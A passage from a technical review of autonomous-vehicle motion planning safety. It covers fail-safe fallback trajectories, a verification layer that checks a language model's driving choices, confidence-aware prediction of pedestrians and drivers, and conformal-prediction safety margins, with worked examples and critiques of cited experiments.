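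They demonstrated this in a simulated emergency on a three-lane highway. As the ego vehicle started to overtake, a car in the left lane braked to a stop, the car behind it swerved into the centre lane, and the car being overtaken slowed down. The stochastic planner alone had ignored this combination as too unlikely, and it collided. With the fallback, the vehicle returned to the right-hand lane, waited for the swerving car to get clear and overtook later. A planner that used only fail-safe trajectories also stayed safe but never overtook.

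Brüdigam and colleagues chose that emergency because the stochastic planner fails in it, and they note that such collisions are unusual even when other vehicles do something unlikely. They also ran 1,000 simulations with random starting positions and had no collisions. But every other vehicle kept its lane and speed in these simulations, so the result is little evidence of safety when forecasts are wrong.

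The fail-safe trajectory accounts for other vehicles braking at up to 9 m/s², accelerating forward at up to 5 m/s², and accelerating sideways at up to 0.4 m/s². With that sideways limit, a car that is driving straight can move at most 0.8 m sideways within the 2 s horizon. The guarantee therefore does not cover a sudden swerve, which would be much faster.

The two calculations were also too slow. Together they took an average of 0.26 s in ordinary traffic and 0.37 s in the emergency, but the vehicle needed a new command every 0.2 s. When a calculation is late, the program uses its stored fallback. That is safe, but with calculations this slow, a real vehicle would be braking much of the time. The program ran in Matlab, which is slow, so a faster implementation might solve this.

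Nobody has tested this planner and the contingency planner on the same scenes. In principle, the contingency planner should be smoother, because its shared segment already prepares for the fallback. Brüdigam and colleagues acknowledge that their vehicle can alternate between aggressive steps and interventions, and they avoided this by making the stochastic planner less aggressive. But their fixed limits cover sudden hard braking from the start, which the learned limits may not.

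### Checking a language model's decisions

The verification layer doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can also supervise planners that nobody knows how to verify. Pek and colleagues report that the modules in their prototype needed only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for companies to prove the code correct. Engineers could then replace or retrain the planner without certifying the new version.

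*SanDRA* applies this to a large language model. The model receives a written description of the scene and ranks three pairs of actions, such as slowing down and staying in lane. For each pair in turn, the program computes where the ego vehicle could go if it carried out those actions without entering another vehicle's worst-case occupancy. If the ego vehicle has nowhere to go at some time within the horizon, the program rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the vehicle uses a fail-safe trajectory.

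In one city scene, a user had told the system to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The program rejected this because the ego vehicle would have had no free space after 2.4 s. It also rejected the second choice, moving right at constant speed, and accepted the third, slowing down in the same lane.

In this check, the program slightly overestimates where every road user can go, including the ego vehicle. This makes the check more cautious about other road users but less cautious about the ego vehicle, because the extra space may contain no path that the real car could drive. The vehicle therefore still needs a concrete trajectory and a fallback.

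The main test compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in a highway simulator. Each result comes from 30 runs of about six seconds.

| Runs completed without a collision | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93% | 53% | 77% |
| SanDRA, checking likely movements only | 83% | 73% | 83% |
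| SanDRA, checking worst-case occupancies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case occupancies allowed for accelerations of up to 12 m/s². The vehicle used its fallback in 4% to 8% of time steps and, in completed runs, travelled 2% to 16% less distance than DiLu. When the researchers also required every plan to obey formal traffic rules, the fallback rate rose to about 26%, mainly because the simulator started the vehicle too close to the car ahead.

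In the second row, the check covered only likely movements, so the vehicle could enter a situation with no safe action left, and a fallback triggered then came too late. Adding the traffic rules to this version helped, but one of the 30 runs in dense four-lane traffic still ended in a collision, even though the vehicle had used its fallback in a quarter of the time steps.

The experiments that produced the perfect scores didn't test the full guarantee, though. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger version of its "slower" command instead of a verified fail-safe trajectory.

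The safety check took 0.033 s on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 s to answer, during which a car at 30 mph travels 75 m, and a small model running locally took 0.67 s. Checking all 12 possible pairs of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for one to answer, so the delay in this design comes mainly from the language model.

### Fallback layers in deployed vehicles

A fallback can fail, so some designs include several. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a planner that gives each driving manoeuvre both an intended path and a fail-safe trajectory. It rejects the manoeuvre if the fail-safe trajectory touches any area that other road users could occupy in the worst case, and then tries the next-best manoeuvre. If none passes, the vehicle's remaining options, in order, are to continue its last plan, follow the stored fail-safe trajectory, or make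 an emergency stop.

The emergency stop needs no verification because it is meant for cases where the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory have already failed. In the simulated test, Spieker and colleagues made the rule for starting a lane change too optimistic. Without the check, the vehicle pulled out in front of a faster car and collided 3.4 s later. With the check, the vehicle stayed in its lane until the car had passed.

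According to their public descriptions, Waymo's, NVIDIA's and Wayve's systems each combine a learned driving model with a separate check or backup. To judge what that check or backup guarantees, an outsider would also need to know the limits assumed for other road users' behavior, which final states count as safe and how often it intervenes.

Crash investigations and recall filings can show more about how a fallback behaves, as they did for Uber's delayed emergency braking in Tempe and Cruise's reflexive planner.

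A verified fail-safe trajectory might not have prevented Cruise's left-turn crash. The Prius went straight from a right-turn lane, and a check that assumed lawful driving could have ruled out that possibility.

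## Widening predictions when someone behaves unexpectedly

Cruise's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, although the car was going too fast to take the corner. A planner can use such evidence by comparing a road user's behavior with the model's predictions. The ego vehicle relies on the predictions while they match the behavior, and allows for a wider range of movements when they don't. *Model confidence* is a running estimate of how well a model's predictions match a road user's current behavior.

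Set-based programs such as SPOT also widen their predictions when a pedestrian breaks a traffic rule, by no longer assuming that the pedestrian will follow it. Model confidence changes by degrees, and it can fall even when nobody has broken a rule.

### How one surprising action changes the forecast

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of human choice. A person in state x chooses action u with probability

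P(u | x; β) = exp(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, u′)),

where the sum covers every available action u′. Q scores how well an action serves the person's assumed goal. For someone walking to a known place, Q is minus the length of the whole remaining walk, so a step that makes the walk 1 m longer scores 1 lower.

The coefficient β sets how much the score matters. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if it is large, the person almost always takes the highest-scoring one. Cognitive scientists usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model fits, because a person who looks irrational may be responding to something the model leaves out, such as a spill on the floor.

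After each observed action, the program revises the probability b(β) of every possible value using Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β)·b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′)·b(β′).

Suppose a model assumes that a pedestrian on the pavement is walking to a bus stop. They can keep walking (Q = 0), stop (Q = −1) or turn towards the road (Q = −2). β is either 0 or 2, and the program starts with a 10% probability that it is 0.

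| Action | Probability if β = 0 | Probability if β = 2 | Forecast at the start | Forecast after one turn towards the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep walking | 33% | 87% | 81% | 49% |
| Stop | 33% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Turn towards the road | 33% | 1.6% | 5% | 24% |

When the pedestrian turns towards the road, the probability that β is 0 rises to

0.1 × 0.333 / (0.1 × 0.333 + 0.9 × 0.0159) ≈ 0.70.

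The program now gives another move towards the road a 24% chance instead of 5%. It applies these probabilities at every future step, so the forecast covers a much larger area.

Confidence returns more slowly than it falls. One turn towards the road multiplies the odds of β = 0 by 21, while one ordinary step divides them by only 2.6. The pedestrian must take three ordinary steps to bring the probability of β = 0 back to about 12%.

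A long run of ordinary behaviour can make the program slow to react. After five ordinary steps by the pedestrian, the probability of β = 0 would have been below 0.1%, and the turn would have raised it only to 2%. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the probabilities back towards equality after each observation, so that old evidence counts for less. Their program uses about ten values of β and can estimate the person's destination at the same time.

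### The quadcopter test

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation where a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, had to cross the same room. They compared their method with two planners that kept β fixed, one at 10 (high confidence) and one at 0.05 (low confidence).

When people walked straight to a destination the program knew, all three planners did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the program didn't know about, the adaptive planner almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two. When people visited two known destinations and then walked to an unknown one, the planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

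The low-confidence planner came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive one did, even though it should have been the most cautious. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that a very wide forecast leaves little probability in any one place. The room was 3.66 m square, and the planner avoided a 0.3 m square around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, a square of that size would contain them only 0.7% of the time, below the planner's 1% limit on collision risk. An allowance for flight errors made the square larger, so the effect may have been small. It would matter less for a car, which takes up far more ground.

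### What the 1% covers

The method's probabilistic safety certificate combines a worst-case calculation for the quadcopter with a forecast of where the person will be. A program called FaSTrack calculates in advance how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, given limits on disturbances such as wind. At each point on the path, the planner allows for that error, adds up the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision, and rejects the point if the total exceeds 1%.

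The limit applies to each point separately, so the planner would treat a path with ten points at 0.9% each as having a 0.9% collision risk, when the total could be up to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that frequent replanning makes up for it because the quadcopter can change course as soon as the estimated risk rises. That is reasonable for a drone with a top speed of 0.25 m/s in each direction. An ego vehicle at 30 mph needs far more room to stop, so it may detect the higher risk too late.

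The 1% is also only as accurate as the forecast. The model assumes that people either stand still or walk at about 1 m/s, so even β = 0 doesn't allow for anyone running. It also assumes that people ignore the quadcopter. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but they present this as a demonstration and give no collision statistics.

### Keeping every sufficiently likely action

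Suppose a model includes two destinations, one to a person's left and one to their right, but the person is heading for a point midway between them. At each step, the model may assign a 30% probability to walking straight ahead. Six such steps in a row then have a probability of 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, so a planner with a 1% limit could treat the ground straight ahead as free.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using the probabilities only to decide which actions to keep. The program keeps only actions whose probability is at least a threshold δ. It then computes everywhere the person could get to using those actions, without treating any of them as more likely than another. In the example, a threshold of 20% would keep all six steps, so the prediction would include the ground straight ahead.

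To find that region, the program uses *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which works like a boundary spreading across a map. The boundary starts as a small ring around the person. At each point on it, the program finds the permitted action that would push the boundary outwards fastest, and moves it accordingly. In mathematical terms, the region is wherever a function V is zero or less, and V changes over time according to

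∂V/∂t + max ∇V · f(x, u) = 0.

Here f(x, u) is the movement that action u produces, ∇V points outwards at the boundary, and the maximum is over the permitted actions. The state x includes both the person's position and the probability of each destination, because each step the person might take would change those probabilities, and therefore which actions the program permits next.

In a simulation of the midway example, a robot that used ordinary Bayesian forecasts collided with the person, while one that used the new region went around them safely. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The new region was larger than the ordinary forecast but much smaller than one covering every direction the person could walk.

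The guarantee depends on the probability threshold δ. If the program keeps every action that is likely enough given the person's real intention, the region contains everywhere those actions could lead. The region doesn't account for an action to which the model wrongly assigns a probability below δ, such as a sudden turn back.

### Model confidence in driving

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses model confidence, β, in a safety monitor for cars. The monitor computes the zone of situations in which the ego vehicle could no longer avoid a collision if the other driver did the worst thing possible, and takes over from the planner at the edge of that zone. To keep the zone small, it leaves out actions that have a very low probability under a model of the other driver. The model assumes that drivers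 respond to one another, either by giving way or by expecting the other to do so. When its predictions fail, β falls and nearly all physically possible actions become likely enough to include, so the zone grows back to its full size.

The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner in a simulated roundabout. Each figure is an average over 20 encounters.

| Other driver | Full worst-case zone | Zone based on model confidence |
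|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model expects | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| Behaves roughly as expected | 29.8% | 7.3% |
| Distracted, ignores the ego vehicle | 42.1% | 41.7% |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. When the researchers removed β and made the monitor always rely on the model, the ego vehicle collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters. The model provides most of the benefit with cooperative drivers, but model confidence kept the smaller zone safe. But the distracted driver held the same steering and acceleration throughout, which gave the program time to detect the unexpected behavior.

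Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The drivers entered the confidence-based danger zone less often than the full one, but the monitor would still have intervened in some situations that they handled without help.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, combine the two kinds of calculation differently. Their program first looks up whether another car is inside a worst-case danger zone computed in advance. It then estimates a collision probability only if the car is inside, using a neural network's forecast of the car's acceleration. The program widens that forecast when the car's recent accelerations don't match it, for example because the network was slow to detect the start of a lane change.

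### Regions for every confidence level

When confidence changes, the program needs a new region within a fraction of a second, but Hamilton-Jacobi calculations are slow. Earlier programs computed a few regions in advance and used the closest match. This is hard with a neural predictor, whose forecasts also depend on the map and the surrounding traffic.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, trained a second neural network to produce the region the other car can reach for any combination of starting speed and limits on steering and acceleration. Checking a region for a possible collision then took 3.7 ms on average. The network only approximates the region, so it could leave out some places the car can reach.

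They applied it to Trajectron++, a deep-learning predictor that gives a normal distribution for another driver's steering and acceleration. Their program divides the variance by β, which ranges from 1 at full confidence to 0.03 at the lowest, where the distribution is 5.8 times as wide. The program then computes where the other driver's car could go over the next 3 s.

They tested this on two recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, which they chose by looking for rare manoeuvres that the predictor was likely to get wrong. In the tests, a simulated ego vehicle approached a junction at 21 m/s (47 mph).

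In one scene, a stationary car in the right-hand lane began a U-turn. Trajectron++ predicted that the car would stay still or move slowly. Without model confidence, the ego vehicle detected the danger 10.5 m before the stop line. It braked at 10 m/s², stopped in the middle of the junction and collided with the car. With model confidence, it detected the danger 52.5 m before the line and stopped in time by braking at 4.2 m/s².

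In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars around them stayed stopped. Because those cars were stopped, Trajectron++ predicted that this driver would wait too. Without model confidence, the ego vehicle detected the danger 5.8 m before the line and crashed. With model confidence, it detected the danger 47.8 m before the line and stopped by braking at 4.6 m/s². In both scenes, model confidence made the warning come about two seconds earlier.

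Two seconds is a large gain, but these scenes are weak evidence of how well the method works in general. Nakamura and Bansal adjusted the lowest value of β by hand until the vehicle was safe in these same two scenes. They also don't report how often the vehicle would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

Even the widest region was far from a worst case. The program set the limits on steering and acceleration using only the central 7.5% of each distribution. At the lowest confidence, those limits contain only about 41% of the original forecast's probability. The region partly offsets this by allowing the other driver to hold the most extreme permitted steering and acceleration for all 3 s.

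### Recent versions

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang et al., 2025) uses a related estimate in a planner for city traffic. The planner adjusts a neural network's forecasts by assuming that other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle, for example by making room for it to merge. It checks whether the adjusted or the original forecast better matches what each driver does. If the adjusted forecast is wrong, the planner relies less on that driver's cooperation.

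In closed-loop simulation, adding this estimate improved the time-to-collision score, especially in lane changes through dense traffic. Other scores didn't change consistently. But the estimate only compares two forecasts. If a driver does something that neither forecast predicted, the estimate may barely change, and the planner doesn't switch to a worst-case region.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the original method much faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their program simulates 8,192 possible walks for each person in parallel on a graphics processor, drawing each walk's destination and β value from the current probabilities. A forecast for one person took 8 ms, compared with 2.5 s for a simple version on an ordinary processor.

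Lu and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot that moved at up to 1.1 m/s through a room with as many as five people. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. They solved this by assigning almost no probability to fast movement by anyone who was standing still. In a road vehicle, the same change would nearly rule out the possibility that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb runs into the road. The robot also had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed.

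### When the warning comes too late

All these methods widen the forecast only after they observe a surprising action. In Tempe, the woman's steady walk across the road could have given such a program several seconds' warning if it had kept her earlier positions. A child who runs out from behind a parked car gives no such warning, and neither does an adult who stands at the kerb like everyone else and then steps out.

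*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculated how quickly a program could notice that its model was wrong. In one example, a robot in a bookshop assumes that a person is walking to the door. It observes them every 0.45 s and starts with equal probabilities for β = 0 and β = 1. Even if the person acts in the most revealing way, the robot needs between 0.9 and 2.7 s to become 90% sure that β is 0, depending on where the person starts. It takes longest in narrow spaces, where people who want to go elsewhere may have to move towards the door anyway. It also takes longer if the robot starts confident in its model.

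At 30 mph, an ego vehicle travels 12 m in 0.9 s and 36 m in 2.7 s. A pedestrian who is 1 m from the kerb and turns towards the road at 1.4 m/s reaches it in 0.7 s, before even the fastest of these warnings. A car's sensors measure more often than every 0.45 s, so the car could probably react sooner, but several measurements of the same footstep provide little more evidence than one.

The vehicle therefore still needs a fallback that covers the first surprising movement within fixed limits. Model confidence can help it decide how to drive after that.

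The same kind of calculation can help set the branching time of a contingency plan. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an ego vehicle turning left while an oncoming driver might turn left or go straight. When the plan branched after a fixed 0.33 s, the vehicle often had to commit to a branch before it could infer what the other driver was doing. With the driver's two options initially assigned equal probabilities, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 m, where a negative gap means that they overlapped. When the plan branched only after the longest time the program might need to reach 90% confidence in what the driver was doing, the average was 0.55 m. The gaps varied widely between runs, so this positive average doesn't show that every run was free of collisions.

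### When the model lacks the right goal

Low confidence doesn't always mean that a person is hard to predict. In the quadcopter test, the program lost confidence because people were walking to a destination that wasn't on its list, but they moved quite normally, and a constant-velocity forecast might have done well. In a city, a vehicle whose map lacked a new bus stop might become overly cautious around everyone walking to it.

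Tian and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their driver model with one that assumed other drivers ignore the ego vehicle. Drivers who slowed to let it in looked unpredictable under this model, so confidence in the model stayed low. The monitor overrode the planner 24.7% of the time, about as often as with the full worst-case zone.

Fisac and colleagues suggest using low confidence as a signal to re-estimate the model, for example by looking for another destination. The vehicle has to stay cautious until the program finds one. Bansal and colleagues calculated how long confidence can take to return in one simple case. Their program started with a 90% probability that a person was moving at random, although the person was walking roughly straight ahead. The probability that the person was walking roughly straight ahead took 3.2 s to reach 90% if they kept exactly to the expected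 direction, and up to 11.2 s if they kept about 15 degrees to one side.

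## Sizing safety margins from past prediction errors

Model confidence widens a forecast only after a road user does something surprising. A planner can also leave room from the start by measuring how far off its past predictions were and staying at least that far from every forecast position. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing this distance so that it covers the prediction error in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. It works with any predictor, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated.

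### From recorded errors to a radius

The usual version is *split* conformal prediction. Engineers divide their recorded tracks into two groups, one to train the predictor and the other, the calibration set, only to measure its errors. For each calibration track, the program forecasts the road user's position, say, two seconds ahead and measures the distance to the actual position. It sorts these distances and uses one of the largest as a radius. On the road, it draws a circle of that radius around each new two-second forecast.

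With K recorded errors and an accepted miss rate α, the radius is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 errors and a target of 90%, p is 100 × 0.9, so the radius is the 90th smallest error.

This works because, if the new error comes from the same conditions as the 99 recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the radius. The argument holds for any shape of error distribution, whereas the Gaussian ellipses, which were meant to contain 99% of pedestrians but left out 11 or 12 in 100, assume a normal distribution.

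The argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors from separate tracks in the same kind of traffic usually meet this condition, but successive errors for one pedestrian usually don't, because a forecast that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a tenth of a second later.

High coverage targets require many recorded errors. For 99% coverage, the program needs at least 99. With only 98, the formula requires the 99th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the program has to treat the region as unlimited.

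### An average over cases

The 90% coverage is an average, and coverage can be much lower for a particular kind of case. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Long, Zhao and colleagues, is the source of the earlier nuScenes error figures. It also reports a calibration of a constant-speed forecast six seconds ahead. A random sample of 1,000 tracks gave a radius of about 24.0 m, which covered 90.1% of the remaining tracks. That radius is larger than necessary for vehicles driving straight but too small for turning vehicles, which need 29.7 m for 90% coverage.

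The 90.1% is also an average over 1,000 random choices of calibration tracks. An operator has only one calibration set, and the radius covered less than 90% in 45% of the trials. Such shortfalls are usually small, since coverage typically varies by about one percentage point between calibration sets of 1,000 errors and by about three between sets of 99. Long and colleagues also tried stricter rules that take a slightly higher-ranked error. A radius of 26.8 m reached 90% coverage in every trial.

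A circle of that size would cover a whole junction. Conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors but doesn't reduce them, so only a better predictor would give the planner a smaller circle with the same coverage.

### A planner that uses the radius

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put these circles into a planner. At every future step, the planned position x of the ego vehicle has to satisfy

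distance(x, forecast position) ≥ s + C,

where s is the required safe distance and C is the radius for that step. If the pedestrian ends up within C of the forecast, the real distance is at least s.

A trip has many steps, and one prediction error larger than the margin may be enough for a collision, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the accepted risk among the steps. A 5% risk over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step. With 2,000 calibration tracks, the margin's radius at each step is the 1,996th smallest error, and only four errors are larger.

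This division is conservative because it adds up the risks as if misses at different steps never coincided, but a pedestrian far from the forecast at one step is usually far from it at the next. In a simulated scene with three pedestrians, the regions contained all of them at every step in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%), above the required 95%.

When the vehicle replans in every cycle, the proof has two conditions besides exchangeability:

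- The planner must find a path that keeps the required distances in every cycle. If there is none, the guarantee ends, and the vehicle needs a separate fallback.
- The ego vehicle's movements must not change how other road users behave.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA, at a junction with four pedestrians. The vehicle drove for 30 seconds and made a new plan for the next five seconds twice a second. It came closer to a pedestrian than the safe distance in one of 100 runs. The accepted risk was five in 100.

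The result is weaker support for the theory than it seems. To keep the planner running, the researchers let it relax the distances when the vehicle didn't move as the planner's model expected. They also used the smallest of the radii calculated for different moments of the trip. The proof covers neither change. They had too little data to divide the risk among all 60 steps of the trip, so they divided it among 30, and the calculated risk applies to only half the trip. Even with 30 steps, each radius was the second-largest of 1,500 errors, so one or two unusual pedestrians in the calibration set could determine the margin.

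Real traffic would also require a far lower risk than 5% per junction. At an accepted risk of one in a million per 30-step trip, the program would need about 30 million calibration tracks before the formula gave a finite radius. A large operator may be able to record that many, but the tracks would have to match the traffic where the vehicle later drives.

### Adjusting the radius while driving

Traffic changes during a drive, and calibration errors from the morning may not represent the evening. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the exchangeability condition and let the program correct itself. After each forecast, it updates a working miss rate αₜ:

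αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − miss).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the road user ended up outside the last region and 0 otherwise. The program then uses αₜ₊₁ in place of α to choose the next radius. A miss lowers this rate and makes the next region larger, while a success raises it slightly and lets the region shrink.

Suppose the target is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and the program keeps using the same 99 calibration errors. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, and each success raises it by 0.005.

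| Misses in a row | Working miss rate | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90th smallest error |
| 1 | 0.055 | 95th smallest error |
| 2 | 0.010 | Largest error |
| 3 | −0.035 | Unlimited |

After the third miss, the region covers everything, so the planner has no permitted path and the vehicle must use its fallback. Every forecast then counts as a success, and after nine successes the radius is finite again. At ten updates a second, this takes about a second.

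A smaller step size avoids these jumps but makes the program slower to react. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which included forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. With that value, the working rate would fall below zero only after 23 misses in a row.

Their guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen to defeat the program. In the example, the observed miss rate after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most

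(0.9 + 0.05)/(0.05·T) = 19/T.

After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is between 8.1% and 11.9%. After 100, which might be ten seconds of driving, it can differ from 10% by up to 19 percentage points, so up to 29 of the 100 regions could have missed.

The guarantee covers only this long-run miss rate, not the chance of a miss in the next second. A program that repeatedly drew an unlimited region nine times and then a single point would also miss about 10% of the time. All the misses could fall in the few moments when somebody steps into the road. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the one for exchangeable data.

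A planner also can't score a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed, and a vehicle at 30 mph travels 27 m in that time. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, handle this delay by keeping a separate working miss rate for each forecast length and updating it with the forecast that has just come due. Their formal guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, they rely on recent errors remaining a good guide to the next errors. They tested the planner on a drone that had to avoid a flying frisbee.

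Like model confidence, the adaptive version reacts only after a forecast has failed.

### Calibrated on straight driving, tested on turns

A fixed radius can miss its coverage target when vehicles behave differently from those used to calibrate it. Using nuScenes data, Long and colleagues calibrated a radius on 1,000 vehicles that were driving straight and tested it on vehicles that were turning. The region was meant to contain the vehicle's true position in 90% of cases but did so in only 66.9%.

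The radius needed for 90% coverage was almost the same in Boston (23.9 m) and Singapore (23.7 m). With a constant-speed forecast, the error depends mainly on how a vehicle moves, so this result may not hold for learned predictors, whose errors can also depend on local road layouts and driving habits.

Engineers can group scenes and calibrate a separate radius for each group. It is safer to group them by something visible in advance, such as whether the other vehicle is approaching a junction, than by whether it turns. Calibrating on turning vehicles would give the 29.7 m they need, but the ego vehicle has to choose the radius before the other driver turns, and a program that could already detect the turn wouldn't forecast a straight path. Each group also needs its own calibration errors, and rare groups may have too few for a high target.

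Another solution is to add an allowance for the difference between calibration and later driving. *Distributionally robust* planning does this by considering every distribution of errors within a stated distance of the recorded one and choosing a margin large enough for all of them. Some errors under each distribution can still exceed this margin.

*Robust* conformal prediction adds a similar allowance to a conformal radius. The table shows both methods on the turning vehicles.

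| Method | Assumed difference from straight driving | Radius | Coverage of turning vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | None | 20.3 m | 66.9% |
| Robust conformal | Errors change by up to 8 m | 31.1 m | 91.8% |
| Distributionally robust | Errors change by up to 8 m | 31.5 m | 92.3% |
| Robust conformal | Up to 5 m, and any amount in 5% of cases | 36.7 m | 96.9% |
| Distributionally robust | Up to 5 m, and any amount in 5% of cases | 33.1 m | 94.1% |

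Both methods restored coverage only because the allowance was large enough for this change. An engineer who had never measured turns might have allowed 2 m and still fallen well short of the 29.7 m required. Long and colleagues acknowledge that every method of this kind needs the size of the change as an input, and that estimating it from data is still an open problem.

The distributionally robust method can give a finite margin even with too few recorded errors for the conformal formula to give a bounded region. However, proving that the margin is sufficient requires facts about the true distribution that are normally unknown. In their test without a change of manoeuvre, Long and colleagues simply tried adding 1 m and 3 m. Adding 3 m gave a radius of 26.9 m, almost the same as the strictest conformal rule, so neither method had a clear advantage in that test.

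### When caution changes how others behave

Even in the same city with the same manoeuvres, the ego vehicle can invalidate its own calibration. Suppose engineers record it passing pedestrians at the kerb at a steady speed. Nearly all of them wait, so the forecasts are accurate and the radius is small. When the planner adds this radius as an extra margin, the vehicle slows near the kerb, and some pedestrians respond by crossing. The forecasts are now wrong more often than in the recordings, so the radius is too small.

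Recalibrating with new recordings gives a different radius, which again changes how the vehicle drives and therefore how the pedestrians behave. Two papers from November 2025 try to solve this problem by calibrating in rounds, one starting with a large margin and the other with none.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, begin with a radius r that the engineer already knows to be safe. The vehicle drives the resulting plan many times, and the program finds the radius q that covers the errors in those runs. It can't simply switch to q, because a new plan may cause new reactions. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is

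(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

The coefficient κ combines how far other road users could shift when the plan changes with how much the plan changes when the radius does. In a quadcopter simulation, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. By the sixth round, the radius had fallen to about 1 m.

Each round has the chosen coverage if κ is below 1, the assumed limits on people's reactions are right, and the calibration runs were not unusually favourable. The proof that the radius eventually settles requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter test didn't meet that condition, but its radius settled anyway.

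Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. The target was 90% coverage over five seconds. Their method settled at a radius of about 0.78 m and kept coverage at the target. A radius calibrated once, without the reaction, was about 0.54 m, and its coverage fell to almost zero. Recalibrating without the allowance for new reactions also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, but coverage then recovered.

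These coverage figures overstate the danger, because a pedestrian who leaves the region by stepping away from the car is unlikely to be hit. In the quadcopter test, none of the methods led to a collision, but the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the test couldn't show whether the new method was safer.

The larger obstacle is collecting the data. In each round, the car drove the same five-second plan 1,000 times in the same scene, without replanning. An operator could not repeat a scene that many times on a real street and would have to use simulation, with pedestrians whose reactions follow a model.

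In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) start with no safety margin. In each round, their program records 250 encounters, calculates a new radius for the margin, and moves the current radius most of the way towards it. The program stops when the radius barely changes. One version also retrains the predictor in each round. They compared both versions with a single calibration on 1,000 encounters, in simulations of two or three vehicles with crossing paths. They accepted a miss rate of 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

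| Method | Vehicles | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the region | Goal reached without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 2 | 43% | – | 57% |
| Calibrated once | 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 2 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 2 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| No margin | 3 | 35% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 3 | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
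| Recalibrated in rounds | 3 | 1% | 11% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 3 | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

A margin calibrated only once was far too large with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other. It was too small with three vehicles that all used margins, and the regions missed four times as often as they should have. An engineer therefore can't assume that a vehicle's influence on others always makes its old margin too small.

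Recalibration brought the miss rates much closer to the targets, but it didn't always make driving safer. With two vehicles, the single calibration was the only method without a collision. With three vehicles, recalibration alone missed slightly more often than the target allowed, and its radii began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran further rounds. Their guarantee applies only after the radius and everyone's behaviour have settled, which hadn't happened in that test.

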